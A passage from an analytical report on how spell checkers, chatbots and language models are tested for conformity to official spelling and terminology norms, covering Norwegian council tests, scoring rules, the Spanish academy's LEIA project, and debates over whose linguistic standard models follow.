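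Text B has about 140 words and no errors. In each written standard, it contains 30 forms that the norm permits but writers seldom use, which the council calls traps. The sentence *Mange blautdyr gjømmer seg nede på botnen* ("Many molluscs hide down on the bottom") has three, where most people would write *bløtdyr*, *gjemmer* and *bunnen*.

Text B can detect narrowing because its traps are rare but correct. Most misspellings are rare, so a checker that marked every rare form could do well on Text A without using the norm at all. On Text B it would mark the traps, and its suggestions would show which forms it was steering writers towards. Some users had told the council that programs were marking unusual but correct forms more often than before. The council thinks this may be a sign that machine learning has made the programs follow frequency, much as preference training can make a model avoid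 *hoppa*. However, Text B measures only the pressure on writers, who can ignore a red line.

The council calculates three figures, each from 0 to 1:

- *Error recall* is the number of planted errors the checker marks in Text A, divided by the number planted.
- *Suggestion precision* is the number of marks in Text A that come with at least one correct suggestion, divided by all its marks there.
- *Error precision* is the number of traps in Text B minus the number of marks, divided by the number of traps.

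Nine marks in a text with 30 traps therefore give an error precision of 0.70. Marks on words the council had not meant as traps also count, so false alarms anywhere in the text lower the score. The usual definition of precision, the share of marks that are justified, would be useless here because no mark in an error-free text is justified.

The total score is a weighted average:

score = 0.60 × error recall + 0.25 × suggestion precision + 0.15 × error precision

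The council gives error recall the most weight because finding errors is a checker's main task. That weighting makes sense for someone choosing a checker, but the total score is a poor measure of whether a checker follows the norm. A checker that found every error and always suggested a correct fix, but marked all 30 traps as wrong, would still score 0.85.

This happened in the June 2025 round, when Google Docs marked 12 words in a nynorsk text that contained 22 traps, for an error precision of 0.45. Its nynorsk total of 0.55 was still the highest of the three large products, ahead of Pages at 0.50 and Word at 0.48.

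### What seven products did

No product met the requirement in 2026. The checkers found between about 35 and 65 per cent of the errors in bokmål, and between about 40 and 70 per cent in nynorsk. They were best at finding misspelled and wrongly inflected words, but still missed many. None caught a comma error or a wrong preposition. Only Korrektoren and the bokmål checkers in Word and Docs caught any confusion of *og* and *å*.

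On average, about 80 per cent of the marks in bokmål came with a correct suggestion, compared with only 65 per cent in nynorsk. The council acknowledges that this measure is lenient, because one correct suggestion is enough no matter how many wrong ones appear with it. LibreOffice sometimes offers 15 suggestions, which is little help to a pupil who doesn't know the answer.

The counts for the error-free nynorsk text follow from the totals that Språkrådet reports.

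| Product | Wrong marks in nynorsk Text B | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs | 9 | best total of the three large products; marks equal to about 30 per cent of the traps in bokmål too |
| Apple Pages | 1 | uses the checker built into the operating system |
| Microsoft Word | 0 | a correct suggestion for fewer than half its marks in nynorsk |
| Korrektoren | 1 | best total in both written standards; no wrong marks in bokmål |
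| LibreOffice Writer | 0 | up to 15 suggestions for one word |
| IntoWords | 0 | tested through its grammar function |
| Skoleskrift | 1 | behaves much like Pages; the testers could not turn off autocorrect |

The seven checkers made 21 wrong marks in the bokmål text. For 14 of them they suggested a more conventional form, and seven of those suggestions came from Docs. In nynorsk, Docs suggested a bokmål form three times. The council concludes that Docs does the most to steer writers' choices. The suggestions support this, because gaps in a checker's vocabulary would not by themselves explain a tendency to suggest conventional forms. But most of the evidence that checkers narrow writers' choices comes from Docs, and the other six made only three wrong marks between them in nynorsk.

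The council published the result for Korrektoren, an unreleased product from a small developer, to show that a good Norwegian checker is possible. Korrektoren did better than the checkers from three of the largest companies in the world. The developer had asked the council for advice in 2025, which may have helped. Korrektoren still falls some way short of the requirement, so its result shows that the large companies could do better, but not that anyone could fully comply with the law as the council interprets it.

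The council also asks whether schools should be limited to approved writing programs, as they are to approved dictionaries. Requiring approval would give these scores legal consequences, unlike a voluntary mark such as the quality seal the Spanish academy has proposed. The test would have to be considerably larger if the scores were used this way.

### Small samples and new texts

If a checker finds 18 of 36 errors, its true success rate on similar errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 65 per cent. That range is as wide as the gap between the worst and best products in bokmål. Comparisons between products are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because all seven had the same errors to find, but differences of a few points still mean little.

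A clean result on Text B is also weaker evidence than it looks. A checker that wrongly marks one rare form in ten has about a 4 per cent chance of marking none of 30 (0.9 to the power of 30). Word's zero wrong marks in nynorsk therefore make an error rate above 10 per cent unlikely, but they are compatible with a rate of 5 per cent, which a pupil who prefers the rarer forms would notice every day. This calculation treats the traps as a random sample of rare forms, but the council's staff picked forms they suspected would cause trouble.

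None of this weakens the main finding. Under an absolute requirement, a single missed error is enough to fail, and every product missed many.

Following a product over time is harder because the council changes the texts. It could not reuse the first set because it had shared those texts with the companies. The table gives error precision in nynorsk for the three large products. The figures for 2026 come from the counts above.

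| | December 2024 – January 2025 | June 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Pages | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Docs | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Word's figures probably reflect the test texts more than Word itself. It seems more likely that the 22 traps of June 2025 happened to include words Word didn't recognize than that Microsoft damaged its checker and then repaired it. The council also switched from the desktop version to the web version after the first round. The rise for Docs is large and steady enough to suggest a real improvement in nynorsk, but its error precision in bokmål rose from 0.79 to 0.82 and then fell to about 0.70.

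Språkrådet warns against giving such comparisons much weight, and it publishes its 2026 texts in full, so developers can now tune their products to those too. Testing the same secret set of forms in every round would solve much of this problem. The council could draw the set at random from the official dictionaries, which already record the permitted variants, and publish a separate set as examples.

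### Chatbots

Språkrådet's *Språket i KI-genererte tekster* (2025) explains that a chatbot can't be graded against a fixed answer key because, unlike a correction program, it writes its own text, and a different one each time. Språkrådet couldn't use correction programs to count the errors either, because its own tests had found those programs unreliable, so people had to read every text.

In October 2024 the council tested only ChatGPT and counted only formal errors, such as wrong inflections and commas. It found two to three errors per 320-word page in bokmål and about eight in nynorsk. In a larger round in April and May 2025, it tested four chatbots: ChatGPT 4.5, Microsoft Copilot, Le Chat from the French company Mistral, and the University of Oslo's NorMistral-11b, an earlier relative of the model in Samuel and colleagues' fluency experiment.

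The first three each wrote ten factual texts and ten short stories in each written standard, and NorMistral wrote five and eight. The prompts were short, such as one asking for a long story in "correct nynorsk" about Matias, who fells trees with his father and uncle. The council deliberately gave no further instructions about language, though it believes that doing so could have improved the results. The test therefore measures a chatbot's default performance, which may be below its best.

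Six experienced proofreaders marked the 68,635 words, and two of them then reviewed every text again to make the decisions consistent. This time they also counted the worst *text errors*, meaning broken logic, poor links between sentences and phrases no Norwegian would use. No spelling norm covers a phrase such as *han tok et raskt sukk av koppen*, literally "he took a quick sigh of the cup". The table converts the council's figures to errors per 320-word page, with and without the text errors.

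| | Bokmål, all errors | Bokmål, formal errors only | Nynorsk, all errors | Nynorsk, formal errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.7 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Copilot | 4.1 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| Le Chat | 7.1 | 4.1 | 10.7 | 8.4 |
| NorMistral | 4.3 | 1.6 | 7.3 | 3.9 |

Formal errors are the better measure of conformity and the only fair basis for comparison with the first round. ChatGPT's formal error rate hardly changed in bokmål but fell from about 8 to 5.5 errors per page in nynorsk. This comparison is rough because the texts and model versions differed. NorMistral makes the fewest formal errors in both written standards, but it makes so many text errors that it loses this advantage when they are counted. The council does not rank NorMistral, Copilot and ChatGPT because the differences in their totals are not statistically significant.

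The gap between bokmål and nynorsk is significant for all four. It is widest in grammar and inflection, where Copilot made about 15 times as many errors in nynorsk as in bokmål. Models have far less nynorsk to learn from, since only 10 to 15 per cent of the population use it, according to *NorEval* (2025), a collection of tests for Norwegian language models.

Part of the gap comes from how the council counted errors. It included switching between permitted forms, following a tradition that a writer who uses *sola* for "the sun" should not use *solen* later in the text. Nynorsk has many such choices. The council concedes that these errors are not necessarily serious and may inflate the nynorsk figures.

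Counting them has another problem. A chatbot that always wrote the most common variant would never waver, so its error count would fall as its language narrowed. The chatbot test has no equivalent of Text B to reveal this. The simplest remedy would be to ask each chatbot to proofread Text B and count how many of the 30 forms it changes. Another would be to count how often its own texts contain the rarer variants and compare this with Helset's figures for published writing. Wavering could still appear in the results, but as a separate figure.

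These error counts date from spring 2025. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT 4.5 with several later models, and the University of Oslo was about to release an improved NorMistral when Språkrådet published its report. Språkrådet says its advice on responsible use does not depend on the exact numbers. That was reasonable when every text it had generated needed thorough proofreading, but newer models would have to be tested to see whether their texts still do.

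### One sentence, several right answers

Reading tens of thousands of words for every new model is slow, so researchers usually prefer a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program can score. Ármannsson and colleagues at the University of Iceland published one for Icelandic spelling and grammar in 2025, *Playing by the Rules*. As Språkrådet describes it, each item pairs a correct sentence with a copy that contains an error. The system receives the faulty sentence, and a program compares its answer with the correct one and lowers the score for any difference.

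Comparing a model's output with a stored answer works well where the norm accepts only one form, but Norwegian bokmål sometimes accepts more than one. For example, the stored correction of *Hun svara ikke og hoppa ned* ("She didn't answer and jumped down") might be *Hun svarte ikke og hoppet ned*. The norm rejects *svara* but accepts *hoppa*, so a model that corrects only *svara* follows the norm but doesn't match the stored answer.

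| Past tenses in the model's answer | Exact match with the stored answer | What the norm says |
|---|---|---|
| *svarte*, *hoppa* | wrong | correct, and the writer's variant is intact |
| *svarte*, *hoppet* | right | correct, but the model replaced a permitted variant |
| *svara*, *hoppa* | wrong | one error remains |
| *svara*, *hoppet* | wrong | one error remains, and the model replaced a permitted variant |

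Only an answer that narrows the writer's language gets full marks, so a developer who trained on this score would teach the model to remove *hoppa*.

Partial credit does not help. A common method is to count how many letters one would have to insert, delete or change to reach the stored answer, known as the Levenshtein distance. The best answer, with *svarte* and *hoppa*, and the worst, with *svara* and *hoppet*, are both two letters away, so they get almost identical scores.

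Storing every correct version soon becomes impractical. If each of the 30 traps in Text B had just one permitted alternative, and a writer could combine them freely, the text would have 2^30 correct versions, more than a billion.

The council considered an existing Norwegian set, which a master's student had made from texts by second-language learners and their teachers' corrections. The council rejected it because it had only one answer per sentence, marked errors only by sentence, and had not been checked in detail. *NorEval* includes the same material among its 24 datasets. It tested five instruction-tuned models, which are models given extra training to follow requests, and all five scored lower on Norwegian language knowledge than the models they were built from. Meta's Llama 3, for example, fell from 28.4 to 13.7. The extra training may have damaged the models' Norwegian. They may also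 have rephrased sentences more freely when correcting them, and scoring against a single stored answer does not separate good rephrasings from bad ones.

### A score that accepts a set

A better scoring rule uses the sets of accepted forms that a training target also needs. For each slot i in the text, let A(i) be the set of forms the norm accepts there, given the written standard and the date, and let y(i) be the form the model wrote. Then

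conformity = number of covered slots where y(i) is in A(i) / number of covered slots

Both numbers exclude slots the norm does not cover, so a new compound does not affect the score. The choice between *hoppa* and *hoppet* does not affect it either. Dividing by slots also avoids rewarding a model for writing fewer covered forms, as counting errors per 100 words would. A model can still raise its score by avoiding difficult verbs, so the tester should report the number of slots of each kind.

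When the model edits someone else's text, two more figures are necessary:

repair = rejected forms that the model replaced with an accepted form / rejected forms in the original

retention = permitted variants that the model left alone / permitted variants in the original

Retention counts only slots where the norm allows a choice. In the sentence about the woman who jumped down, the answer with *svarte* and *hoppa* scores 1 for both repair and retention, while the answer with *svarte* and *hoppet* scores 1 for repair and 0 for retention. Text B is in effect a retention test, and the council's error precision is a similar measure.

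Averaging the three figures would be a mistake because a high repair rate could hide a low retention rate, as it does in the council's total. If a user has asked for traditional forms throughout, the tester should leave retention out.

Finding the slots is the difficult part. A program has to distinguish the verb *hoppet* from the noun *hoppet*, "the jump", and treat *gull medaljer* as one slot rather than two. If a model has rewritten a whole sentence, the new sentence may have no slot that corresponds to the original one, and then only conformity still applies. Consistency in nynorsk infinitives needs a separate check of the whole text.

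People would have to check a sample of the program's decisions, preferably against the dictionary. In *NorEval*, native speakers with higher degrees judged examples that tested Norwegian punctuation rules, and on average 92 per cent of their votes agreed with the majority. Agreement was good, but a majority of educated readers can still be wrong about a codified rule.

*Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) uses both kinds of answer key. Its grammar task compares each answer with one corrected sentence, by exact match and by letter distance. Its word-meaning task gives a definition and accepts any of several words. The paper also examines which tasks agree best with people's choices between two chatbot answers. This check is useful for a general benchmark, but a test of whether a model follows a norm could be sound even if it agreed poorly with those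 choices.

### Right meaning, wrong term

The word-meaning task is close to a test of technical terms. Lillepalu and Alumäe drew 1,000 items from Ekilex, the word and term database of the Institute of the Estonian Language, but took the accepted synonyms from a separate database that groups words by meaning. For something that costs a lot, the accepted answers include *kallis*, "expensive", and the colloquial *soolane*, literally "salty". This is a sensible way to test whether a model understands a word, but to test whether it follows a terminology norm, the accepted answers should come from the term bank itself and include only the recommended term and its permitted synonyms.

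An AI vocabulary test could work the same way. The tester gives the model a board's definition and the territory, then asks for the term. For *prompt*, the stored answer would be *instruction générative* for France and *requête* for Quebec. The program should record answers the board discourages separately from answers it has never considered.

A model's terminology can be scored for conformity only if somebody has agreed on the terms. Språkrådet's *Språkstatus 2025* (2025) lists up-to-date, openly available terminology in every subject, in both bokmål and nynorsk, among the requirements that follow from Norwegian legislation. Where a field has no term bank of this kind, conformity has to be scored as "not covered", even if most specialists use the same English word.

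In running text, a tester should judge whether each term expresses the intended concept and whether it is the term the norm accepts for that concept. The next table applies both judgements to a French ministerial circular about language models.

| Word in the circular | Meaning | Term |
|---|---|---|
| *transformeur* | right, the neural network | official |
| *transformer* | right | English, where the rules call for the French term |
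| *transformateur* | wrong, an electrical device | official for another concept |

A program that only searched for official terms would accept *transformateur*, the most harmful of the three, while a reader who judged only whether the text made sense would accept *transformer*.

A medical example shows why the two judgements need separate scores. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of medical knowledge with 1,000 examples in each of nine languages. Two experts reviewed every translation from English and rated its accuracy out of five. Accuracy covered both faithfulness to the meaning and appropriate medical terms, so a translation with the right meaning and an odd term could get the same score as one with good terms and a slight error of meaning.

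The accuracy ratings did not predict how much the experts would change. Reviewers altered 9.1 per cent of the words in the Thai translations, which were rated 4.71 for accuracy, but only 1.8 per cent in the Swahili translations, which were rated 4.50. Different experts reviewed each language and may have had different editing habits, but the pattern is also consistent with some changes having little to do with meaning.

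Conversations with the clinicians support that explanation. The Thai clinician said that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation, so the English form is more standardised and less ambiguous. The Japanese clinician generally preferred Japanese terms but kept English for investigations such as CT scans and liver function tests. A reviewer who changes a Thai term back into English may therefore be adapting a correct translation to match what doctors write. *HealMed* concludes that evaluators should distinguish whether a translation preserves the meaning from whether it follows local clinical usage, though it stresses that only a few clinicians contributed.

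The standard in these examples is usage, because no institution had fixed the terms. A tester can measure how often a model agrees with what Thai doctors write, and that figure may matter more to a hospital, but the tester should not report it as conformity to a codified norm. If a Thai board later adopted official terms, the model might match doctors' usage as often as before but match the official terms much less often.

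*HealMed* also used a language model to judge free-form answers, with separate counts for terminology and safety. In Zulu, the judge found terminology problems in 64.2 per cent of answers and gave low safety scores to 22.5 per cent, which suggests that the two can vary independently. However, *HealMed* compared the judge with medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, so its reliability in Zulu is unknown. The judge and the experts agreed well in Thai (a concordance of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all in Japanese (0.11). Where a board has fixed the terms, testers can limit the risk of judging errors by having experts or a validated judge identify the concept, and then looking up its term in the term bank.

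## Whose norm a model should follow

Testers have to choose a term bank before they can look up the official term for a concept, because a French word for *prompt* that passes in France can fail in Quebec. Developers face the same choice when they train a model. Six parties could claim the right to decide: a national academy or board, a joint body of several countries, the community of speakers, the organisation that deploys the model, the company that developed it, and the user.

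### Grounds of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that authority has to serve the people subject to it, a view he called the service conception. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a person should normally accept an authority's directives if following them, rather than judging each case alone, helps the person act on reasons they already have. For example, a Norwegian pupil has a reason to avoid losing marks, and will do so more reliably by following the official dictionary than by relying on feel. The dictionary therefore has authority over the pupil's exam spelling, but not over the spelling of a novelist who wants a character to misspell words. On this view, the same institution can have authority over one text and not another by the same person.

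Raz also held that a directive replaces some of the reasons behind it rather than simply adding to them. If a reward combines a penalty for *svara* with the raters' preference for it, the norm is just one more weight, and enough raters can outweigh it. Discarding the raters' judgements on that verb and taking the label from the dictionary is closer to what Raz meant.

An institution can pass his test through expertise, by knowing more than the people who follow it, or through coordination, by settling a question that people need to answer in the same way. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, in *What Is Law?* (2012), modelled coordination with one seller, two buyers and no police. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating. A boycott deters the seller only if both buyers join, so a buyer who boycotts alone loses trade and gains nothing.

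Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer loses 1 by boycotting and gains 4 if the other buyer joins. If the other joins with probability p, the expected gain is 4p − 1, so a boycott is worthwhile only when p is above one quarter. An institution that publicly classifies acts as wrongful or acceptable can raise p above that level, because each buyer expects the other to consult the same classification. But the buyers will use the classification only if it is close enough to their own judgement. Hadfield and Weingast therefore expect a workable legal order to be public, clear and stable, and to let people present new facts and arguments.

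Spelling works similarly, because readers do most of the enforcing. *Regulación del español en la inteligencia artificial* (Iglesias Sánchez, 2025) quotes Santiago Muñoz Machado, the director of the Spanish academy, as saying that the academy cannot punish offenders but that society rejects incorrect usage.

Neither theory requires giving the people affected a say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do require it, because they want those people to negotiate the standards. Their say matters little when any consistent answer would do, but much more when a norm favours one region's words over another's.

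| | Coordination | Expertise | Representation | Openness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National academy | strong within its territory | strong on the standard language | weak where members elect one another | often gives reasons, but changes slowly |
| Joint body | strong across borders | strong if every country contributes | depends on how countries share power | slower still |
| Speaker community | weak until it agrees on a written form | strongest on its own variety | strong | open, but often without a procedure |
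| Deploying organisation | strong for its own texts | strong on its field and readers | weak | staff and customers can complain |
| Developer | very wide reach | strong on models, weaker on local usage | weak | depends on the company |
| User | none beyond the conversation | strong on the purpose of the text | one person only | immediate |

No candidate is strong on every ground, but they often don't need to compete, because a user knows what a text is for and an academy knows which forms the norm accepts. They conflict when two of them claim the same decision, as when an academy in Madrid and a company in California both determine which Spanish words a phone keyboard recognises.

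### LEIA, the Spanish academy's AI project

The Spanish academy, known as the RAE, tried to resolve that conflict by agreement. In November 2019, at a congress of Spanish-language academies in Seville, it launched LEIA, short for "Spanish Language and Artificial Intelligence". According to ESMARTCITY (2019), a Spanish technology news site, the project aimed to protect good Spanish in the digital world and to use AI for tools that help people write correctly. The academies and several technology companies signed a declaration of intent. Iglesias Sánchez names Telefónica as the initial partner, followed by Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Facebook and Twitter.

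The companies promised little. Google agreed to follow the academy's criteria "as far as possible", according to RAE's *La Real Academia Española y Google presentan los resultados de su colaboración* (2023). That wording leaves Google to judge what is possible.

The project received public money later. The academy and the government signed an agreement on 9 March 2022, and on 21 December the government awarded a grant of five million euros from European recovery funds. The decree behind the grant, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2022), justified a direct award on the grounds that the academy was already collaborating with the state secretariat for AI, which made LEIA the most suitable project. Iglesias Sánchez quotes another passage, which calls the academy the only body with sufficient capacity and competence. This argument from expertise is debatable because Spanish has 22 other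 academies.

The work with Google produced its main results in December 2023. Google Search began showing definitions from RAE's dictionary to anyone in the world who looked up a Spanish word, and Google added the dictionary's word list to Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. RAE reports better corrections and smoother switching between Spanish and English, but gives no figures.

The keyboard change addressed a problem that Muñoz Machado had described earlier that year. He said that some keyboards with autocorrect treated almost 10 per cent of the dictionary's words as nonexistent, and that most of these words were from the Americas. A word list from the academy can stop software that favours frequent words from rejecting them. To find out whether it did, someone would have to type the missing words into Gboard before and after the change.

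The plan that attracted the most attention was a digital seal certifying that AI and other tools used Spanish appropriately. ESMARTCITY (2022) reported that the government agreement provided for this seal. At a meeting with Telefónica, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, Muñoz Machado said the academy hoped to issue certificates once it was sure that machines handled Spanish as competently as people do. Portal Político also quoted him as saying that the academy found it harder to impose its standard on machines and wanted to persuade the companies to adopt it.

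The academy does not appear to have issued a seal to anyone. A revised schedule of March 2025, in BOE's *Resolución de 12 de abril de 2025, de la Subsecretaría* (2025), lists nine lines of work, from a technical office to the digitisation of old books, but no seal. *The RAE Advances on the Shoulders of the Giant of Artificial Intelligence*, Lorenci's (2025) account of the finished project, does not mention one either.

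| Part of LEIA | Status in the latest account |
|---|---|
| Dictionary definitions in Google Search | in place since December 2023 |
| Dictionary word list in Gboard | in place by December 2023 |
| Observatory that scans a million expressions a day for unlisted words | in use inside the academy, November 2025 |
| Checker for spelling, vocabulary and grammar | in use inside the academy, November 2025 |
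| System for answering questions about Spanish | in use inside the academy, November 2025 |
| Tool for collecting regional varieties | in use inside the academy, November 2025 |
| Digital archive of the academy's word slips | created by November 2025 |
| Seal of quality | no record that the academy issued one |

Some of these tools suit a codified norm well. The checker suggests changes but never makes them automatically, and it links to the academy's explanation so the writer can see the rule and disagree. In November 2025 the academy promised the public free access "soon" but gave no date.

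The academy gained a different kind of power over models on 9 April 2025, when it signed an agreement with two ministries, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and other bodies to build open language models for Spanish and Spain's other official languages. The agreement, printed in BOE's *Resolución de 10 de junio de 2025, de la Subsecretaría* (2025), calls the academy the "guarantor of orthodoxy". Under it, the academy specifies the linguistic criteria that the models must meet, supplies texts and reviews models for conformity with standard Spanish.

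This goes further than the companies' promises, because the academy takes part while the models are being built. But the clause listing its tasks sets no pass mark or penalty for failing. Språkrådet has less influence over the products it tests, but it publishes its texts and scores, so anyone can check its verdict.

To award a seal, the academy would also need some independence from the companies whose products it certifies. RAE (2024) names Fujitsu, using technology from Amazon Web Services, as the contractor for the observatory, the checker and two other parts of LEIA. Amazon also makes Alexa, a voice assistant the academy might one day have to certify. An outside body should therefore run the tests, although this link doesn't show that the academy would favour Alexa.

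### The unity of Spanish

The academy justifies LEIA mostly on grounds of coordination. Muñoz Machado warned that if AI used Spanish without guidance, "digital dialects" could emerge and endanger the unity that lets 590 million people understand one another. The academy has had preserving this unity as its main aim for three centuries.

The benefit is real, but the danger of the language splitting into dialects is speculative. Evidence from Norwegian checkers and from preference training suggests that software makes language more uniform instead. The agreement of April 2025 also lists loss of vocabulary among the risks. That risk has better support, and it is a reason to protect regional words more than to defend a single standard.

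Iglesias Sánchez doubts that LEIA will protect them. She argues that the project abandons the academies' established motto, "unity in diversity", in favour of a simplified international Spanish that suits technology companies and the Spanish economy. LEIA is part of a government programme for the "new economy of language", which has more than 1.1 billion euros of public investment. The other academies support LEIA, but the Madrid academy leads and runs it. The companies take on a new role enforcing the norm.

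She also points to the academy's corpus of twenty-first-century Spanish, in which more than 30 per cent of the word forms come from texts written in Spain. Spain has about 49 million people, or roughly 8 per cent of the nearly 600 million Spanish speakers the academy counts. The academy presents Spain's share of the corpus as an improvement on earlier versions. This imbalance would do most harm if developers trained a model on the corpus and the model copied its word frequencies. It matters less for a checker that only looks words up, because the dictionary can list a Mexican word and a Spanish one as equals.

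Her evidence for a *simplified* Spanish is weaker. She acknowledges that nobody can yet say for certain which varieties will count as correct, and the plans she criticises include collecting regional vocabulary and accents. Her objection that this collection depends on volunteers is stronger. By November 2025 the academy had tested the collection at data-gathering events and with 1,500 fifth-grade children, which is a start but doesn't guarantee balanced data. The April 2025 agreement gives the other academies a role in covering dialects, though only "in accordance with the RAE".

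The entry for LEIA in OECD's *Project on Spanish Language and AI* (2025), a register of government AI policies, attributes the academy's authority to "the speakers themselves" over 300 years. This long acceptance supports the academy's claim to coordinate Spanish, but it is little evidence that the academy represents speakers, because people can use a dictionary without choosing who writes it. The academy seems aware of this complaint. The headline of El Espectador's *La RAE presenta una nueva edición del diccionario* (2026) describes the October edition, with about 5,000 changes, as more pan-Hispanic and made without AI.

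The reasonable course for a model is to follow the academies' joint norm and treat regional variants as equals. It should not change a Mexican writer's *computadora* ("computer") to *ordenador*, the usual word in Spain. Developers should test for this if a model's training texts come disproportionately from Spain.

### The objection to standard languages

Sociolinguists have a more basic objection that would apply even if all 23 academies shared power equally. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that a "legitimate language" is the variety of dominant groups, which academies codify and schools enforce until people mistake it for naturally correct speech. Speakers of other varieties come to see their own as deficient and have to learn the legitimate one to gain status. Hua and Raley (2026) apply this account to language models in *Optimization Is Not All You Need*.

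Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, describe how the same hierarchy appears in AI. They cite an experiment in which ChatGPT answered people who wrote in eight non-standard varieties of English. Its answers lost more than 84 per cent of each variety's features, and more than 96 per cent for Jamaican, Singaporean, Scottish and African American English. Native speakers also rated the answers 22 per cent worse for demeaning content and 16 per cent worse for stereotyping than answers to standard English.

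Answering people in their own language variety is the obvious remedy, but it has problems too. Models often caricature the variety, and outsiders can use them to imitate a community for fun or fraud. In another study that Smith and colleagues cite, speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used mainstream English. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behaviour is right everywhere, and that who has the authority to decide matters more. They accept that a standard can help people understand one another and gain access to education, but object that these benefits have never been evenly shared.

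This is a strong argument against applying a norm beyond its scope. A school's duty to teach official spelling gives an assistant no reason to correct a message between friends in African American English. Scoring the message by a standard dictionary would count its grammar as errors, when it should be marked "not covered". The argument is weaker against using the standard where a reader will enforce it, as an examiner does. If a model hid the standard from a pupil, the pupil would get lower marks and the hierarchy would remain.

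One reply to the objection as a whole is that a model has to write *some* form of a language, so if nobody declares a norm, the training data and the raters will determine one. Hua and Raley, on the critics' side, come close to this view. They argue that authority over legitimate language has passed from academies and schools to reward models, benchmarks and system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives its model). They write that people could argue with the academies and schools but have no way to appeal to an optimisation procedure.

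That is true of the procedure but not of the people who run it. OpenAI, for example, removed the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins after discovering the reward's effect. Outsiders usually lack a published rule they can challenge and a place to take the complaint.

### English, which has no academy

English is a good test of the reply because no academy sets its spelling. *Which English Do LLMs Prefer?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compiles 1,813 pairs of American and British variants, such as *color* and *colour* or *vacation* and *holiday*, and uses them to examine training texts, tokenisers and generated answers.

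In six large collections of training text, American forms made up 73 to 87 per cent of the spelling variants and 61 to 75 per cent of the vocabulary variants. Wikipedia was the most balanced, and a corpus of books was the least.

A tokeniser splits text into the small pieces a model reads. GPT-4o's tokeniser split American spellings into an average of 2.65 pieces and their British counterparts into 2.77, a gap of about 4.5 per cent. The gap was 16 per cent where the two varieties use different words. Extra pieces make text slightly more expensive to process, but they are weak evidence of bias because British spellings are often longer, as in *travelling* and *catalogue*, and longer words may need more pieces anyway.

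To classify whole answers, Nayeem and Rafiei compared phrases of two to five words with their frequencies in American and British books. A phrase g, with frequencies A in American books and B in British ones, contributes

weight(g) = |log₂(A/B)| × |A − B| / (A + B)

to the side where it is more common. A phrase three times as common in American books adds 1.58 × 0.5, or about 0.79, to the American total. One that is only 1.2 times as common adds about 0.02, so nearly neutral phrases hardly count. Phrases that contain one of the listed variants get extra weight. The method labels the answer American if the American total is larger.

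Nayeem and Rafiei removed every question that contained an American or British variant, then asked for answers in "English" or in "British English". For encyclopedic questions, the table gives the share of answers that the method labelled American.

| Model | "English" | "British English" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% |
| StableLM 2, from a British company | 74% | 70% |

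Newer models have since replaced these and may follow the request better. StableLM shows that a model from a British developer does not necessarily write British English. Its tokeniser gave the same results as GPT-4's, and Nayeem and Rafiei suspect that the company reused GPT-4's. StableLM is also the smallest model in the study, and the next two smallest failed to follow the request almost as often, so all three may be poor at following instructions.

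The default is about as American as the training texts, 72 to 80 per cent of which the same method labelled American. Copying the usage in those texts would therefore explain most of the default, without any influence from raters. But the study did not compare models before and after preference training, so it cannot separate the effect of the texts from that of the raters.

An even split would not obviously be fair either. Americans outnumber Britons by about five to one, but British conventions also have official standing in much of South Asia and Africa. The method measures how closely text resembles published books, which is different from whether it conforms to a norm. For example, it counts *organize* as American, though Oxford University Press has long preferred that spelling in British English.

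Even so, the results support the reply's central point. The models wrote American English in about three-quarters of their answers, although nobody had decreed that they should, and a British school that objects has no ruling to contest. The reply shows that a developer who declines to choose a norm still gives users one, but it does not show that an academy would be fairer to speakers of Jamaican or Indian English.

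English gets its norms from dictionaries, publishers and employers. A newspaper's style guide is a codified norm for that newspaper, and a developer should let the newspaper supply it. So an organisation that deploys a model has more to decide in English than in Spanish or Danish, where an official body has already settled much of the spelling.

### Several standards, or none

A simple solution for languages with two standards is to let the writer choose. In Norwegian, the writer picks bokmål or nynorsk, and the model applies the rules of that standard. This requires software to keep the two apart. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which presents Meta's translation system for about 200 languages, does so by listing them as separate languages. It also lists Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, separately in Arabic and Latin script. Such entries specify the script but don't settle which spelling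 a model should use.

Catalan is harder because two institutions overlap. Under Spain's April 2025 agreement, the Institut d'Estudis Catalans is responsible for the Catalan language as a whole and has members from the Valencian region. The Acadèmia Valenciana de la Llengua sets the official norm for Valencian, which most linguists regard as a variety of Catalan. Each checks models against its own norm. The word for "English" is usually *anglès* in Catalonia and *anglés* in Valencian writing, so a reviewer who accepted only one form would reject good text from the other region. The BOE text treats both bodies as guarantors of correctness, and developers can respect both by choosing the norm according to where a text will be used.

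In languages without an agreed written standard, there is no official ruling on spelling. The model then learns and spreads the choices of the translators a developer hires, even though they did not intend to set a norm. It is better to record the spelling as "not covered", follow the user's own practice and label the training data with the convention the translators used.

Speakers may want to build their own standard, and Smith and colleagues argue that speakers should control the data and the models. Te Hiku Media, a Māori-owned organisation in New Zealand, held a competition in 2018 in which speakers recorded more than 300 hours of annotated audio. It used the recordings to build tools for speech recognition and pronunciation feedback. In Iceland, by contrast, the company Miðeind had 40 volunteers teach OpenAI's GPT-4 about Icelandic grammar and culture. The model may have improved, but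 OpenAI owns it, and Smith and colleagues see no clear way for Icelanders to share the profits.

Community control doesn't by itself remove hierarchy among speakers. Smith and colleagues cite research from Ecuador suggesting that people may see speakers of standard Quechua as better educated but less authentically indigenous than speakers of local varieties. A community that writes one standard still has to decide whose speech the standard should follow, and outsiders can't make that decision for it.

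### When the developer writes the norm

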